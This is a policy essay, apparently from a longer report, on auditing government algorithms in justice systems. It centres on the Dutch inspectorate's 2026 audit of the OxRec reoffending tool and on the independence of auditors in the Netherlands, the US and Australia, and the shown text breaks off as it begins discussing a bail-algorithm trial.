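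An alert of this kind measures how far a draft sentence is from past judgments, which may be wrong, so a judge who repeats a common error gets no alert. Suppose that courts usually give 10 to 14 months for a certain theft, and a judge drafts a sentence of six months because the defendant stole under threat. The software misses the threat and flags the draft. If she raises the sentence to ten months to avoid an argument, that sentence enters the database and makes the next six-month draft look even more unusual.

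Caixin Global (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of China's Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear responsibility for judgments. This may add to the pressure on judges to follow AI alerts, because a judge who ignores one and turns out to be wrong will carry the blame alone.

How often judges give in to the alerts is unknown. Luo does not count the drafts that judges changed after an alert, and Papagianneas, who relied mainly on the courts' own reports, makes no claim about the effect on judges' behaviour. Some courts in Jiangxi hardly used the platform. Researchers could learn more by comparing the spread of sentences before and after alerts arrived, in courts that adopted them at different times. A narrower spread would show that the alerts changed decisions, but researchers would need to reread a sample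 of those cases to tell whether the changes were improvements.

A court elsewhere could adopt the error checks without putting the same pressure on judges. Telling a judge that a debtor has already paid doesn't threaten her independence, nor does telling her privately that a sentence is unusual. The risk comes from telling her superiors that the sentence is unusual before she has ruled. Wu's method looks for patterns across many finished cases, so it would at least leave her free to decide the current one.

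Deviation alerts would be less useful for auditing a drafting tool. If the tool learned from the same past judgments that the alerts use as their standard, its drafts would rarely look unusual, even when they repeated an old mistake. Using the paired eviction files avoids this weakness because it compares the tool's answers with each other instead of with past judgments.

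## Do state audits find faults and get them corrected?

AI systems that audit other AI are still mostly at the planning stage, but the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) has already audited OxRec, the probation service's tool for predicting reoffending, by having people read its code. The three Dutch probation organisations used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 and included its scores in their reports to prosecutors and courts. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), published on 12 February 2026, the inspectorate concluded that the probation service had never applied OxRec correctly since adopting it in 2018.

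### How the inspectorate examined the tool

This was the inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms. In January 2025 it began by asking the probation organisations which ones they used, and they named seven. Some were fairly harmless, such as a program that matches people to community service projects by travel distance and availability. The inspectorate studied four more closely, OxRec and three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, because staff had to use them and the results reached the courts.

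Over ten months, the auditors read scientific studies, policies and training material, and interviewed managers, privacy officers, IT staff and five probation officers. They also had the source code, the design document describing what the software should do, and the version history, which records changes to the code. With these they could tell when each fault began.

To use OxRec, a probation officer enters thirteen characteristics, including age, sex, income and drug misuse. Each answer raises or lowers a total, and a formula turns the total into the probability of a new offence within one or two years. A probability below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium, and anything higher as high. The tool predicts violent offences separately, with thresholds of 10% and 30%.

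The developers had published OxRec's formula, so the auditors calculated what it should give for each of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs and compared that with what the probation service's software gave.

### The faults in the software

OxRec has one formula for people in detention and another for everyone else. The software had swapped them, so detained people got scores that were too low and everyone else got scores that were too high. Suppose a detained man's correct score is 53%, which is high risk. The wrong formula might give him 48%, which is medium risk. A woman who was never detained might go from 27% to 33%, which would move her from low to medium risk.

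The software also treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. This happened to do no further harm, because the swap gave them the right formula.

| | Correct formula | Formula the software used | If someone repairs only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Non-detained | Detained | Non-detained |
| Detained for six months or more | Detained | Non-detained | Detained |
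| Detained for less than six months | Detained | Detained | Non-detained (wrong) |

This makes the repair riskier than it looks, because a programmer who corrects the swap but not the other fault will give short-term detainees the wrong formula for the first time.

The software also used the wrong weight for drug misuse when predicting general reoffending, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. OxRec comes from a Cox regression, a statistical method in which the weights work as exponents, so drug misuse should multiply the rate of reoffending by about 1.77. The software multiplied it by about 1.67. A drug user with a correct score of 40% would have got about 38%. The error changes the risk category only for people close to a threshold, and nobody would spot it by looking at a score.

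### A Swedish model for Dutch defendants

Other problems came from the way the service adapted the tool. The original model also used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The service left out migration background because using it would discriminate by ethnicity, and the Dutch validation data had nothing on severe mental illness. But nobody recalculated the other weights. The software gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners whose data was used to build the model had one. It also treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, and probation officers have nowhere to enter it, so people with psychosis get scores that are too low.

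According to the inspectorate, the right way to remove a variable is to retrain the model without it, because the weights depend on one another. The service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018.

The tool's weights come from data on people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service also applies them to people who have never been to prison, including suspects whom no court has convicted. Before adopting the tool, the service asked its developers at Oxford University to validate it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The tool greatly overstated their risk, so the developers scaled all the predictions down by the same factor. This corrected the average prediction but could not improve how well the tool ranked people by risk. The AUC, which measures this, was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

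Part of the drop may be due to definitions, since 11 of the 13 characteristics are defined differently in the Netherlands. For example, people in the Swedish data counted as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children.

### How much the scores changed

The simulation measured the combined effect of the coding faults and the two missing variables.

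| Share of input combinations | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software understated the probability in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overstated the probability, the average error was 6.2 points, and some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. The average errors were about one point for violence, because the two formulas the software had swapped give more similar results for violence.

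The finding that 21% of categories for general reoffending were wrong soon became the best-known number from the audit. It is a share of possible combinations, not of real people, and the simulation gave rare and common combinations equal weight. The ministry later blamed the figure on the coding faults alone, but the simulation also included the missing variables, so fixing the code would not reduce the figure to zero.

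The auditors found no coding faults in the three tools for sexual offences, which suggests that they were not just looking for faults. They found that only one of the three, STATIC-99R, had been validated on Dutch data, from 1995 to 2002. That study did not test calibration. The risk labels are also confusing. STATIC-99R labels a risk "high" from 19.6%, whereas OxRec does so only above 50% for general reoffending, and officers using STATIC-99R see the label without the percentage.

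### Why publishing the formula did not help

OxRec's formula and weights are published in a scientific journal, so anyone can see which answers raise the score. The published formula was correct, but the probation service's copy of it contained coding faults. A researcher would not have found them by reading the article closely, so publication did not make OxRec as safe as supporters of readable models might have expected.

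To find the error, someone had to take a real report, calculate the score from the thirteen answers, and compare it with the score in the report. A handful of reports would probably have been enough, because the auditors found that the software's probability was always wrong, though sometimes by too little to show after rounding. According to the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms, the probation report goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. The inspectorate found 97 published rulings that mention an OxRec score, and courts publish only some of their rulings. A defence lawyer who had the thirteen answers could have exposed the swap with a calculator, but had no reason to check if they trusted the software.

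Probation officers could not easily notice the faults either. The software did not show them the weights, so they could not see what had pushed a score up. No single person or committee was responsible for the tool, and the people who understood algorithms were spread across three organisations. According to Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate said that the faults had gone unnoticed for so long because nobody checked the systems, and that the organisations lacked the expertise to use them responsibly.

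Two ordinary checks would probably have caught the swap. A programmer could have entered data for ten invented people, calculated their scores by hand and compared the results. A statistician could have tested calibration separately for detained and non-detained people. If 42% of detained people with a score of 35% had reoffended, compared with only 28% of non-detained people with the same score, the difference would have strongly suggested a fault in the formulas. The AUC might not have revealed the fault, because swapping the formulas may barely change the ranking within either group.

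### The warning in 2020

The law professor Gijs van Dijck criticised OxRec in a Dutch law journal in 2020. One of the thirteen characteristics is a score for the person's neighbourhood. He argued that this score could stand in for ethnicity and lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods.

MPs then questioned the minister, who told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that OxRec was an integral part of probation officers' work. The minister said the neighbourhood score distinguished people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity. The probation service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity. Neither explained why the score could not stand in for ethnicity, as Van Dijck had argued it could.

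The service also said that the neighbourhood score changed the prediction by only 0 to 2% on average, which weakens the case for keeping it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Under its framework, an agency may use them only under strict conditions, including showing that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. The inspectorate found that the service had never compared OxRec with a version without them, and concluded that using the two variables broke the ban on discrimination.

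Van Dijck warned about the choice of variables, so a good answer to that warning would not necessarily have uncovered the swapped formulas. But a thorough review of OxRec in 2020 might have led someone to examine the code five years earlier. The academic's complaint led to an examination only when a public body had both the right to see the software and an interest in using that right.

### From first notice to pause

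In July 2025 the inspectorate told the boards of the probation organisations about its first findings, and the ministry heard around the same time. The probation service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The ministry said the service had made some changes after an earlier check of the software, but named only this one. If the service left the six-month fault in place, the repair may have caused short-term detainees to start getting wrong scores.

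OxRec remained in use until the service paused it on 12 February 2026, the day the audit came out. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* still listed it as "In use" on 15 December 2025, with the impact assessment field empty. At the usual rate, the service would have produced about 25,000 OxRec scores between July and February, though the later ones came after the main repair.

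MPs asked why the pause had taken so long. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026), the new state secretary for justice, replied that the service first had to agree on new working methods, and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible. Changing a routine for so many probation officers takes time, but adding a sentence to each report to warn that the score was unreliable would have taken much less. Neither the ministry's letter nor Van Bruggen's answers mention such a warning.

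Publication of the report seems to have mattered a good deal in the decision to suspend the tool. The inspectorate thought it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible and to suspend the tool if that took too long, but the service had told it that a suspension would badly disrupt the service's work. The service made the decision itself, and the ministry attributes it to the report's critical conclusions and to talks with the inspectorate. ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* reported that Jessica Westerik, a director of one of the probation organisations, called the findings confronting and valuable.

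By March 2026, the response to each finding looked like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Repaired in autumn 2025 |
| Other coding faults | Full check of the software before the tool returns |
| No data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires | Assessment of OxRec commissioned |
| Neighbourhood and income as possible stand-ins for ethnicity | Under study |
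| No regular validation | Evaluation protocol planned |
| Wrong scores in past reports | No recalculation announced |

The service repaired the clearest fault within months, probably because nobody could defend it. The response to the finding on discrimination has been slower. The inspectorate described the current use of the two variables as prohibited, while the ministry said only that they could lead to discrimination and that the service would investigate. In an exchange with a member of parliament, the state secretary accepted that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove a variable only if it led to unjustified distinctions between people (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*).

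The service could settle part of this disagreement by retraining OxRec on Dutch data with and without the two variables and comparing the results. If the AUC fell only from 0.70 to 0.69 without them, it would be hard to argue that they substantially improve the tool. If it fell to 0.62, the service would have a much better argument for keeping them, but would still have to show that the benefit outweighed the harm to the people affected.

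The ministry wants to use OxRec again once the improvements are complete, because it thinks the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent. In the meantime, probation officers assess the risk themselves, for example with a colleague checking their work. The inspectorate had asked for a progress report every six months, but the ministry promised parliament only an update in autumn 2026. In early December 2026, there was no public sign that the tool was back in use.

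### Can anyone trace the effect on past reports?

MPs also asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the faults, and whether the government would investigate the consequences. Van Bruggen answered that it was impossible to establish afterwards whether the faults had led to different advice, let alone different decisions by prosecutors or courts. Her predecessor had said the same in February. Both argued that probation advice always rests on a human judgment that nobody can reconstruct later.

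This is true of a single report, since an officer who saw a score of 48% cannot now reliably say what she would have written if it had been 53%. But in their answer, the state secretaries did not mention two things the service could do.

The service could recalculate the old scores. The answers from past cases apparently still exist, since the inspectorate remarked that the service could have retrained OxRec on its own data. This would identify the people whose risk category was wrong. Anyone wrongly labeled high risk who is still serving a sentence or living under strict conditions could then ask for a fresh assessment.

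The service could also estimate the swap's average effect on its advice. When it corrected the swap in autumn 2025, scores for many detained people rose overnight, although the people had not changed. Researchers could compare 1,000 detainees assessed shortly before the correction with 1,000 similar ones assessed shortly after it. If officers recommended release for 400 of the first group and 340 of the second, the faulty scores had probably influenced their advice. If the two numbers were about the same, the officers had mostly relied on other information. Either result would help a court decide how much weight to give the old reports.

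Coenradie asked whether there were known cases in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to a heavier punishment, and was told there were none. This is only mildly reassuring, because the government has not recalculated the scores, which would show where to look for such cases.

### Audits of many systems at once

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine algorithms from different parts of the Dutch government. It applied the same framework to each, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT security. Six of the nine failed at least one basic requirement. The police, for instance, had not checked their crime forecasting system for bias.

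A review like this can compare organisations, which an audit of a single tool cannot. If six of nine fail the same kind of requirement, the cause is probably how the government manages algorithms rather than one careless office. But the result is weaker evidence of whether the algorithms' outputs are wrong. An algorithm that calculates every score correctly can still fail because nobody documented who may change it, and OxRec's formulas could have been swapped even if its documents had been perfect.

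A count of failures doesn't show how many organisations fixed the problems. To find that out, auditors would have to return and repeat the same tests. The Court of Audit's annual financial audits now cover algorithms, so it has a regular chance to return, which is probably more valuable than another large one-off review.

The joint audit of governments' readiness for AI by 12 national audit institutions was broader still, covering matters such as strategies and responsibilities rather than the workings of particular systems. Auditors who asked the Dutch probation service who was in charge of its algorithms would have learned that nobody was, which was an important cause of the trouble. But they would not have found the swap, and the service could have put someone in charge while the software kept producing wrong scores.

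An audit office could use a broad review to choose where to look closely. If an agency cannot name the person responsible for a tool, or produce a validation study of it from the last five years, auditors could sensibly examine the tool's code.

### What the auditors could and could not do

The OxRec audit is good evidence that a state auditor can find serious faults that the people using a tool have missed. The inspectorate's most important advantage was access to the code and its history, whereas Van Dijck had only the published model.

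The technical work was less demanding. OxRec is a short equation, and finding the wrong drug weight meant comparing a number in the code with a number in an article, which a competent programmer with both could do in a day. The simulation took more effort, but it relied on OxRec having a limited number of possible inputs. That method would not work on a language model that reads case files, and no published article gives the correct output for each file. The same team might do well on such a system, but its success with OxRec is weak evidence that it would.

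The number of systems is another difficulty. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that Dutch central government organisations were using or trying out. Its 2022 review had covered nine algorithms, which did not include OxRec, then already four years old. The inspectorate needed ten months to examine four tools in depth. At that pace, one team would take about 21 years to examine 100 tools. Later audits should go faster because the team can reuse its methods, and many tools do not need such close attention. Even so, most systems will go for years without an auditor examining their code.

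OxRec's faults were also easy for a slow audit to catch because they stayed the same for more than seven years, whereas a vendor may replace newer software before the auditors finish.

More staff would help, but audit offices elsewhere have found hiring hard. It would be cheaper to make agencies do the simple checks themselves and send the auditor proof. An agency using a tool like OxRec, for example, could rerun 50 invented cases with hand-calculated scores after every code change and produce a calibration table for each main group every year. The auditor would then repeat a few of the calculations and spend the remaining time on agencies that sent nothing or whose numbers looked odd.

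The choice of tools also limits what readers can infer from the audit about other software. The inspectorate picked the probation service partly because people had already raised concerns about OxRec. Finding coding faults in one of four tools therefore does not mean that a quarter of the government's risk tools have them.

### Measuring whether audits reduce errors

In the OxRec case, an audit led to a repair, but so far nobody has published evidence that the repaired tool works. The quickest test would be to run the 2.9 million combinations through the corrected software. Any remaining differences from the intended scores should come from choices the service made deliberately, such as leaving out migration background. The inspectorate already has the method, so the test would take little work, and it would also show whether the six-month fault is still there.

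Repairing the code to match the intended formula might not make the predictions much better, because the formula is based on Swedish prisoners from long ago. To find out, the service could take people it assessed between 2018 and 2023, whose two-year outcomes are now known, and calculate three scores for each: one from the faulty software, one from the repaired version and one from a model retrained on earlier Dutch cases. If the repaired version were no better calibrated than the faulty one, the service would have a strong reason to retrain OxRec before using it again.

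Testing whether audits work in general is harder, since auditors tend to choose systems that already look bad. An audit office could avoid this by, for example, listing 40 comparable tools, auditing 20 chosen at random, and having a separate team examine all 40 two years later. If that team found serious faults in 5 of the audited tools and 14 of the others, the audits very probably helped.

Such a comparison could understate the benefit, because agencies may fix faults in their own software when they see another agency criticised. The Dutch ministry says the OxRec report prompted it to remind other organisations that work with algorithms to be careful. An audit office could look for this effect by recording when agencies corrected faults on their own initiative and checking whether such corrections became more common in the months after a critical report.

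## How independent are state auditors of the governments they audit?

The Dutch inspectorate that exposed the faults in OxRec is part of the Ministry of Justice and Security, whose minister also answers to parliament for the probation service. An auditor in that position could choose a safer subject, accept a weak explanation or delay a report until nobody is interested, and outsiders might never find out. The usual assurance that the auditor is independent is too vague to settle much of this concern.

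The UK government's 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* that the toolkit does not specify how independent they must be. A tester from another team might qualify even if they answer to the same director as the project manager.

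Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. People who review their own work get 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation paid by the audited body gets 2, the grade they give most outside audits of algorithms today. To get 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by someone other than the audited body and have enforceable rights of access.

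A state auditor's independence depends on five features: who appoints and removes the auditor, who sets the budget, whether the auditor can compel access, who chooses the subjects, and whether the auditor can publish without consent. A combined rating is better than a yes or no, but looking at each feature separately is more useful because a government can change one without changing the others. For example, a minister who cannot dismiss an auditor may still be able to cut the budget.

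| | Dutch justice inspectorate | GAO | US inspector general | European data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The government appoints a senior civil servant | The president nominates and the Senate confirms; removal only by impeachment or joint resolution of Congress | At large departments, the president appoints with Senate consent, and may remove after giving Congress notice and reasons | Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints; dismissal mainly for serious misconduct |
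| Budget | Comes through the ministry | Congress | Usually Congress, sometimes the agency itself | A separate public budget |
| Access | Incomplete legal powers for some tasks | Legal right to agency records | Legal right to agency records | Can demand personal data and enter premises, but cannot supervise courts' judicial work |
| Choice of subjects | Its own, by risk | Mostly requests and mandates from Congress | Mostly its own | Its own, plus complaints it must handle |
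| Publication | Ministers are supposed to leave findings alone | Publishes its own reports | Publishes its own reports | Publishes its own reports |

The data protection authority's independence looks the most secure, because the GDPR requires it to be "complete" and a national government cannot repeal the GDPR. Governments can still break such rules. In 2014 the CJEU held that Hungary had breached the EU law that preceded the GDPR by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The authority's main limitation in auditing court AI is that it cannot supervise how courts process data when acting in their judicial capacity.

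### An inspectorate inside a ministry

On paper, the Dutch inspectorate has the weakest position of the four. Its independence rests on government instructions, not a statute, according to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's annual plan, *Werkprogramma 2026*. Under the instructions, ministers must keep out of its findings, but a cabinet could rewrite them without a vote in parliament. The Dutch inspectorates have long wanted a framework law but still had none when the plan came out in September 2025.

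The inspectorate's legal powers are also too limited for some of its tasks. It and the ministry have listed the gaps together, which is odd because the ministry might benefit from leaving some of them open.

Withholding money may be the easiest way to weaken the inspectorate. Its 2026 budget is €16.2 million, for about 150 full-time posts that cover the police, prisons, asylum and licensed cannabis growers, among other areas. The inspectorate complains that it keeps receiving new tasks while the money comes late or not at all. A 5% cut would remove about €810,000, enough for seven or eight posts at the average cost per post. Those could be all the staff who can read source code, so a cut could end the inspectorate's work on algorithms without an order from a minister.

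The inspectorate does choose its own subjects. In 2025 it published a standard method for investigating algorithms and asked the organisations it supervises which ones they use, to decide where to look next. But to protect its budget, it will not act in 2026 where it lacks a legal basis or funding, or where another body is the main supervisor. The draft Dutch law on the AI Act would make the data protection authority the supervisor for high-risk uses in justice. If the inspectorate keeps its rule, it might leave the next tool like OxRec to that authority, which has better legal protection but knows less about probation work.

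### The removal of the inspectors general

US inspectors general have excellent access because they work inside the agencies they oversee, but they have little job security. During his first term, President Trump removed several of them, citing only a loss of confidence. The law already required him to give Congress 30 days' notice, and in 2022 Congress responded by also requiring detailed, case-specific reasons, as Law & Crime reports.

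On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump removed 17 federal inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued, including the inspectors general for Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, and Labor.

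Government Executive (2025) reported that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but refused to reinstate the inspectors general. If she had reinstated them, the president could have given notice and removed them again 30 days later. When she ruled, he had already nominated successors for four of the eight offices. Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, so the inspectors general may still win some compensation.

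The notice rule gave inspectors general at most a month of protection, but a month can be useful. Suppose an inspector general is two weeks from publishing a report that a benefits model wrongly refuses one claim in ten. With 30 days' notice, the inspector general has time to publish the report, and a congressional committee can call its author to testify. If an email removes the inspector general immediately, the successor decides what happens to the draft.

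*From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted pages as well as the mass firings. There is no public count of the cancelled reports that concerned software.

An agency may also be able to cut its watchdog's budget. According to Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, Bill Pulte, moved to cut his inspector general's funding for the next year by more than 60% after the office had handled an investigation involving him. The office's staff told Congress that they would lose 70% to 80% of their posts and have to stop nearly all criminal investigations. Talking Points Memo calls the cut apparent retaliation. Whatever the motive, an auditor has a reason to be lenient when the person under investigation controls its budget.

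All this weakens Caputo's proposal for auditing agencies' AI, which relies partly on inspectors general. Inspectors general could still report a swapped formula in a risk tool, and the president would probably not object. It would be much harder for them to report that a model is refusing claims because the administration wanted fewer approvals.

### Which auditors *Trump v. Slaughter* reaches

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without cause. The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who wields the president's executive power.

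The justices found that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases itself, and sues companies in the name of the United States. The president can probably now also fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the justices let governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection from such firings.

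The FTC does not audit courts, but it can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example about the accuracy of its risk assessment tool. The commissioners who decide whether to do so now need the president's confidence to keep their jobs.

GAO's audits look safe because the opinion distinguishes executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate, and checking how agencies use AI fits that description well. But GAO's head can also sue to release money that the president has unlawfully withheld, and the justices placed the discretion to go to court at the core of executive authority. A president could challenge that power without challenging the audits.

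The ruling changes less for inspectors general than it might seem to, because the president could already remove them. It is unclear whether Congress can still require the president to give notice and reasons for a removal. The government could argue that any condition on removal is now unconstitutional. The inspectors general could reply that a 30-day wait does not force the president to keep anyone, and that they investigate and report rather than make rules or bring cases. But their position is weaker than GAO's because they work inside the executive branch.

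The people who would read the code hold lower-ranking posts, and the justices did not settle whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers from dismissal. A federal judge has since ruled that it can, though higher courts may disagree. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* describes his decision that the Justice Department broke civil service law when it dismissed a prosecutor without cause. Caputo also points to a category of career posts, created in 2026, whose holders an agency can dismiss at will. AI auditors placed in that category would have little protection against a manager who disliked their findings.

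The ruling interprets the U.S. president's powers, so it does not affect the auditors of most American courts. When a state audit office examines a county's bail tool, for example, state law governs the office.

The majority's argument against independence is persuasive for a body that writes rules for the whole economy, but much less so for auditors, who decide nothing for the public. The majority argued that voters know whom to blame for bad decisions when officials answer to an elected president, and that an official who is free of the president often ends up serving members of Congress instead. But voters can only blame a president for a faulty benefits model if somebody has told them it is faulty, and an auditor whom the president can dismiss is less likely to tell them.

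The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on the procedures agencies must follow. Congress could therefore still require Caputo's dossier for every important AI system, even if it cannot protect the official who checks the dossier. Claimants and journalists could then read it themselves.

### Who will lead GAO

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a 15-year term, the longest fixed term in the federal government. Congress can remove a comptroller general early only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific reasons, and it has never done either, according to David Walker, a former comptroller general, in Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026). But this protection makes the appointment matter more, because it would protect a partisan just as much as a neutral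 expert.

By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three people to the president to head GAO. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* reports that Democrats on the commission say it never met and that Republicans gave them less than 24 hours to submit names. On 16 November 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reported that the president had chosen Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House's budget office, OMB.

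OMB writes the guidance on federal AI that GAO has used as audit criteria. Ueland would therefore oversee audits that test agencies against his old office's rules, and perhaps audits of the rules themselves. His boss at OMB once said GAO "shouldn't exist".

Ueland told senators that he would not be a "lackey" and promised to take advice on when to step aside. He also said he had avoided reading GAO's findings that OMB unlawfully withheld funds so that he would not prejudge them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). One Republican senator thought the White House had followed the letter of the law on appointments but was less sure it had followed the spirit, while Walker calls the process illegal.

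A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the GAO by eight votes to seven on 1 December. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* describes a protest letter from 540 former GAO employees, who feared that the staff could go on producing rigorous work that half of Congress would ignore. *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept the nomination out of a group vote. Its fate was therefore uncertain in early December.

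GAO's recent record is good evidence that its protections have worked so far. It has found that OMB broke the law on withholding funds 12 times, and in November it reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse it could not use. GAO issued the warehouse report under an acting head, who lacked the protection of a 15-year term. But GAO has not gone to court over any of OMB's 12 violations. The senior Democrat on the committee also accused OMB of refusing to cooperate with several audits. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* calls this a common tactic across the administration. An auditor's legal right to see an agency's model is of little use if the agency doesn't respond and the auditor doesn't sue.

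### Robodebt and the Ombudsman

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an auditor can have most of the formal features of independence and still fail. From 2015, the government claimed debts from people on benefits by taking their annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government then demanded some of their benefits back. Its own lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not comply with the law.

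The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, is independent of them by statute and can demand documents. In 2017 the office examined the scheme and criticised how the human services department had introduced it, but did not say that it was unlawful. The government used the office's report to defend the scheme. The averaging continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

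A Royal Commission into the affair reported in July 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office while it was investigating. Some in the human services department had seen the investigation as a chance to, in effect, co-write the Ombudsman's report. The Commission recommended a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and a log of the office's communications with the department under investigation. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and has since introduced legislation on the duty in parliament.

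A duty to help investigators makes it riskier for officials to hide a document. It is less useful when an investigator does not know the document exists, or asks the department whether its scheme is lawful and accepts the answer. The Ombudsman's office could have paid for its own legal advice on averaging, which would have been the legal equivalent of recalculating the scores.

The Dutch inspectorate did recalculate the scores. It was less formally independent than the Ombudsman, but it had the code and could check for itself what the software did. It also contradicted its own ministry, whose minister had defended OxRec's neighbourhood score in parliament in 2020.

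This is still a fairly easy test of the inspectorate's independence, because most of the blame fell on the probation organisations and the minister who had defended the tool had left long before. Nobody yet knows how the inspectorate would handle a fault that threatened a serving minister's main policy, as Robodebt did.

### What a comparison across countries could show

Two cases are too few to show which of the five features matter most. Counting critical reports would not help much either, because an auditor who issues many of them may be brave or may just be examining a badly run government.

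Researchers could instead collect serious faults in government software that became public by any route, including lawsuits, leaks and journalism, and check whether the responsible auditor had already found and published each one. Suppose they found 80 such faults in a dozen countries and sorted them by two features of the auditor.

| Faults the auditor published first | Can compel access to code and records | Cannot compel access |
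|---|---|---|
| Protected from removal | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Not protected from removal | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

In this invented example, access makes a much larger difference than protection from removal. A country with little money or political will for reform should then give its inspectorate the right to see code before debating the inspector-general's term of office. If protection from removal made the larger difference, the American firings would be a bigger loss than the gaps in the Dutch inspectorate's powers.

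In real data, the effects of the five features would be hard to separate, because governments that respect auditors tend to grant all five at once. The table would also omit faults that never became public, and there may be more of these where auditors are weak. Researchers would also have to record whether auditors used their powers, or the Ombudsman would count as an auditor with full access.

Studying changes over time could help with the first problem. If the Dutch parliament passes the framework law, researchers could compare the inspectorates' reports before and after it with those of similar bodies in Belgium or Denmark, where the law stayed the same. They could also compare the share of planned audits finished and published by the inspector general's office at US agencies that lost their inspector general in January 2025 and at those that did not. The president chose whom to remove,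 so the two groups probably already differed, but several years of earlier reports would show how much they differed.

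## Do judges and officials catch the errors of the systems they use?

An agency can accept all of an independent auditor's findings and still argue that the faults did little harm because a person makes the final decision. The Dutch government gave roughly this answer when MPs asked about OxRec. It would be a good answer, and audits would matter much less, if people reliably corrected the software's errors.

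Judges and officials may miss a system's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, or anchoring bias, the tendency to keep their own estimates close to a number they have already seen. But people can also reject a correct score, so frequent disagreement with a tool doesn't prove that they are checking it carefully.

### A randomised trial of bail recommendations

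The best evidence on judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Kosuke Imai, Jim Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. The tool scores arrested people on their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A county formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. Judges saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

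The first report on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), used preliminary data and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, went further and compared the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation alone across 1,891 cases. Their counts give the following rates:

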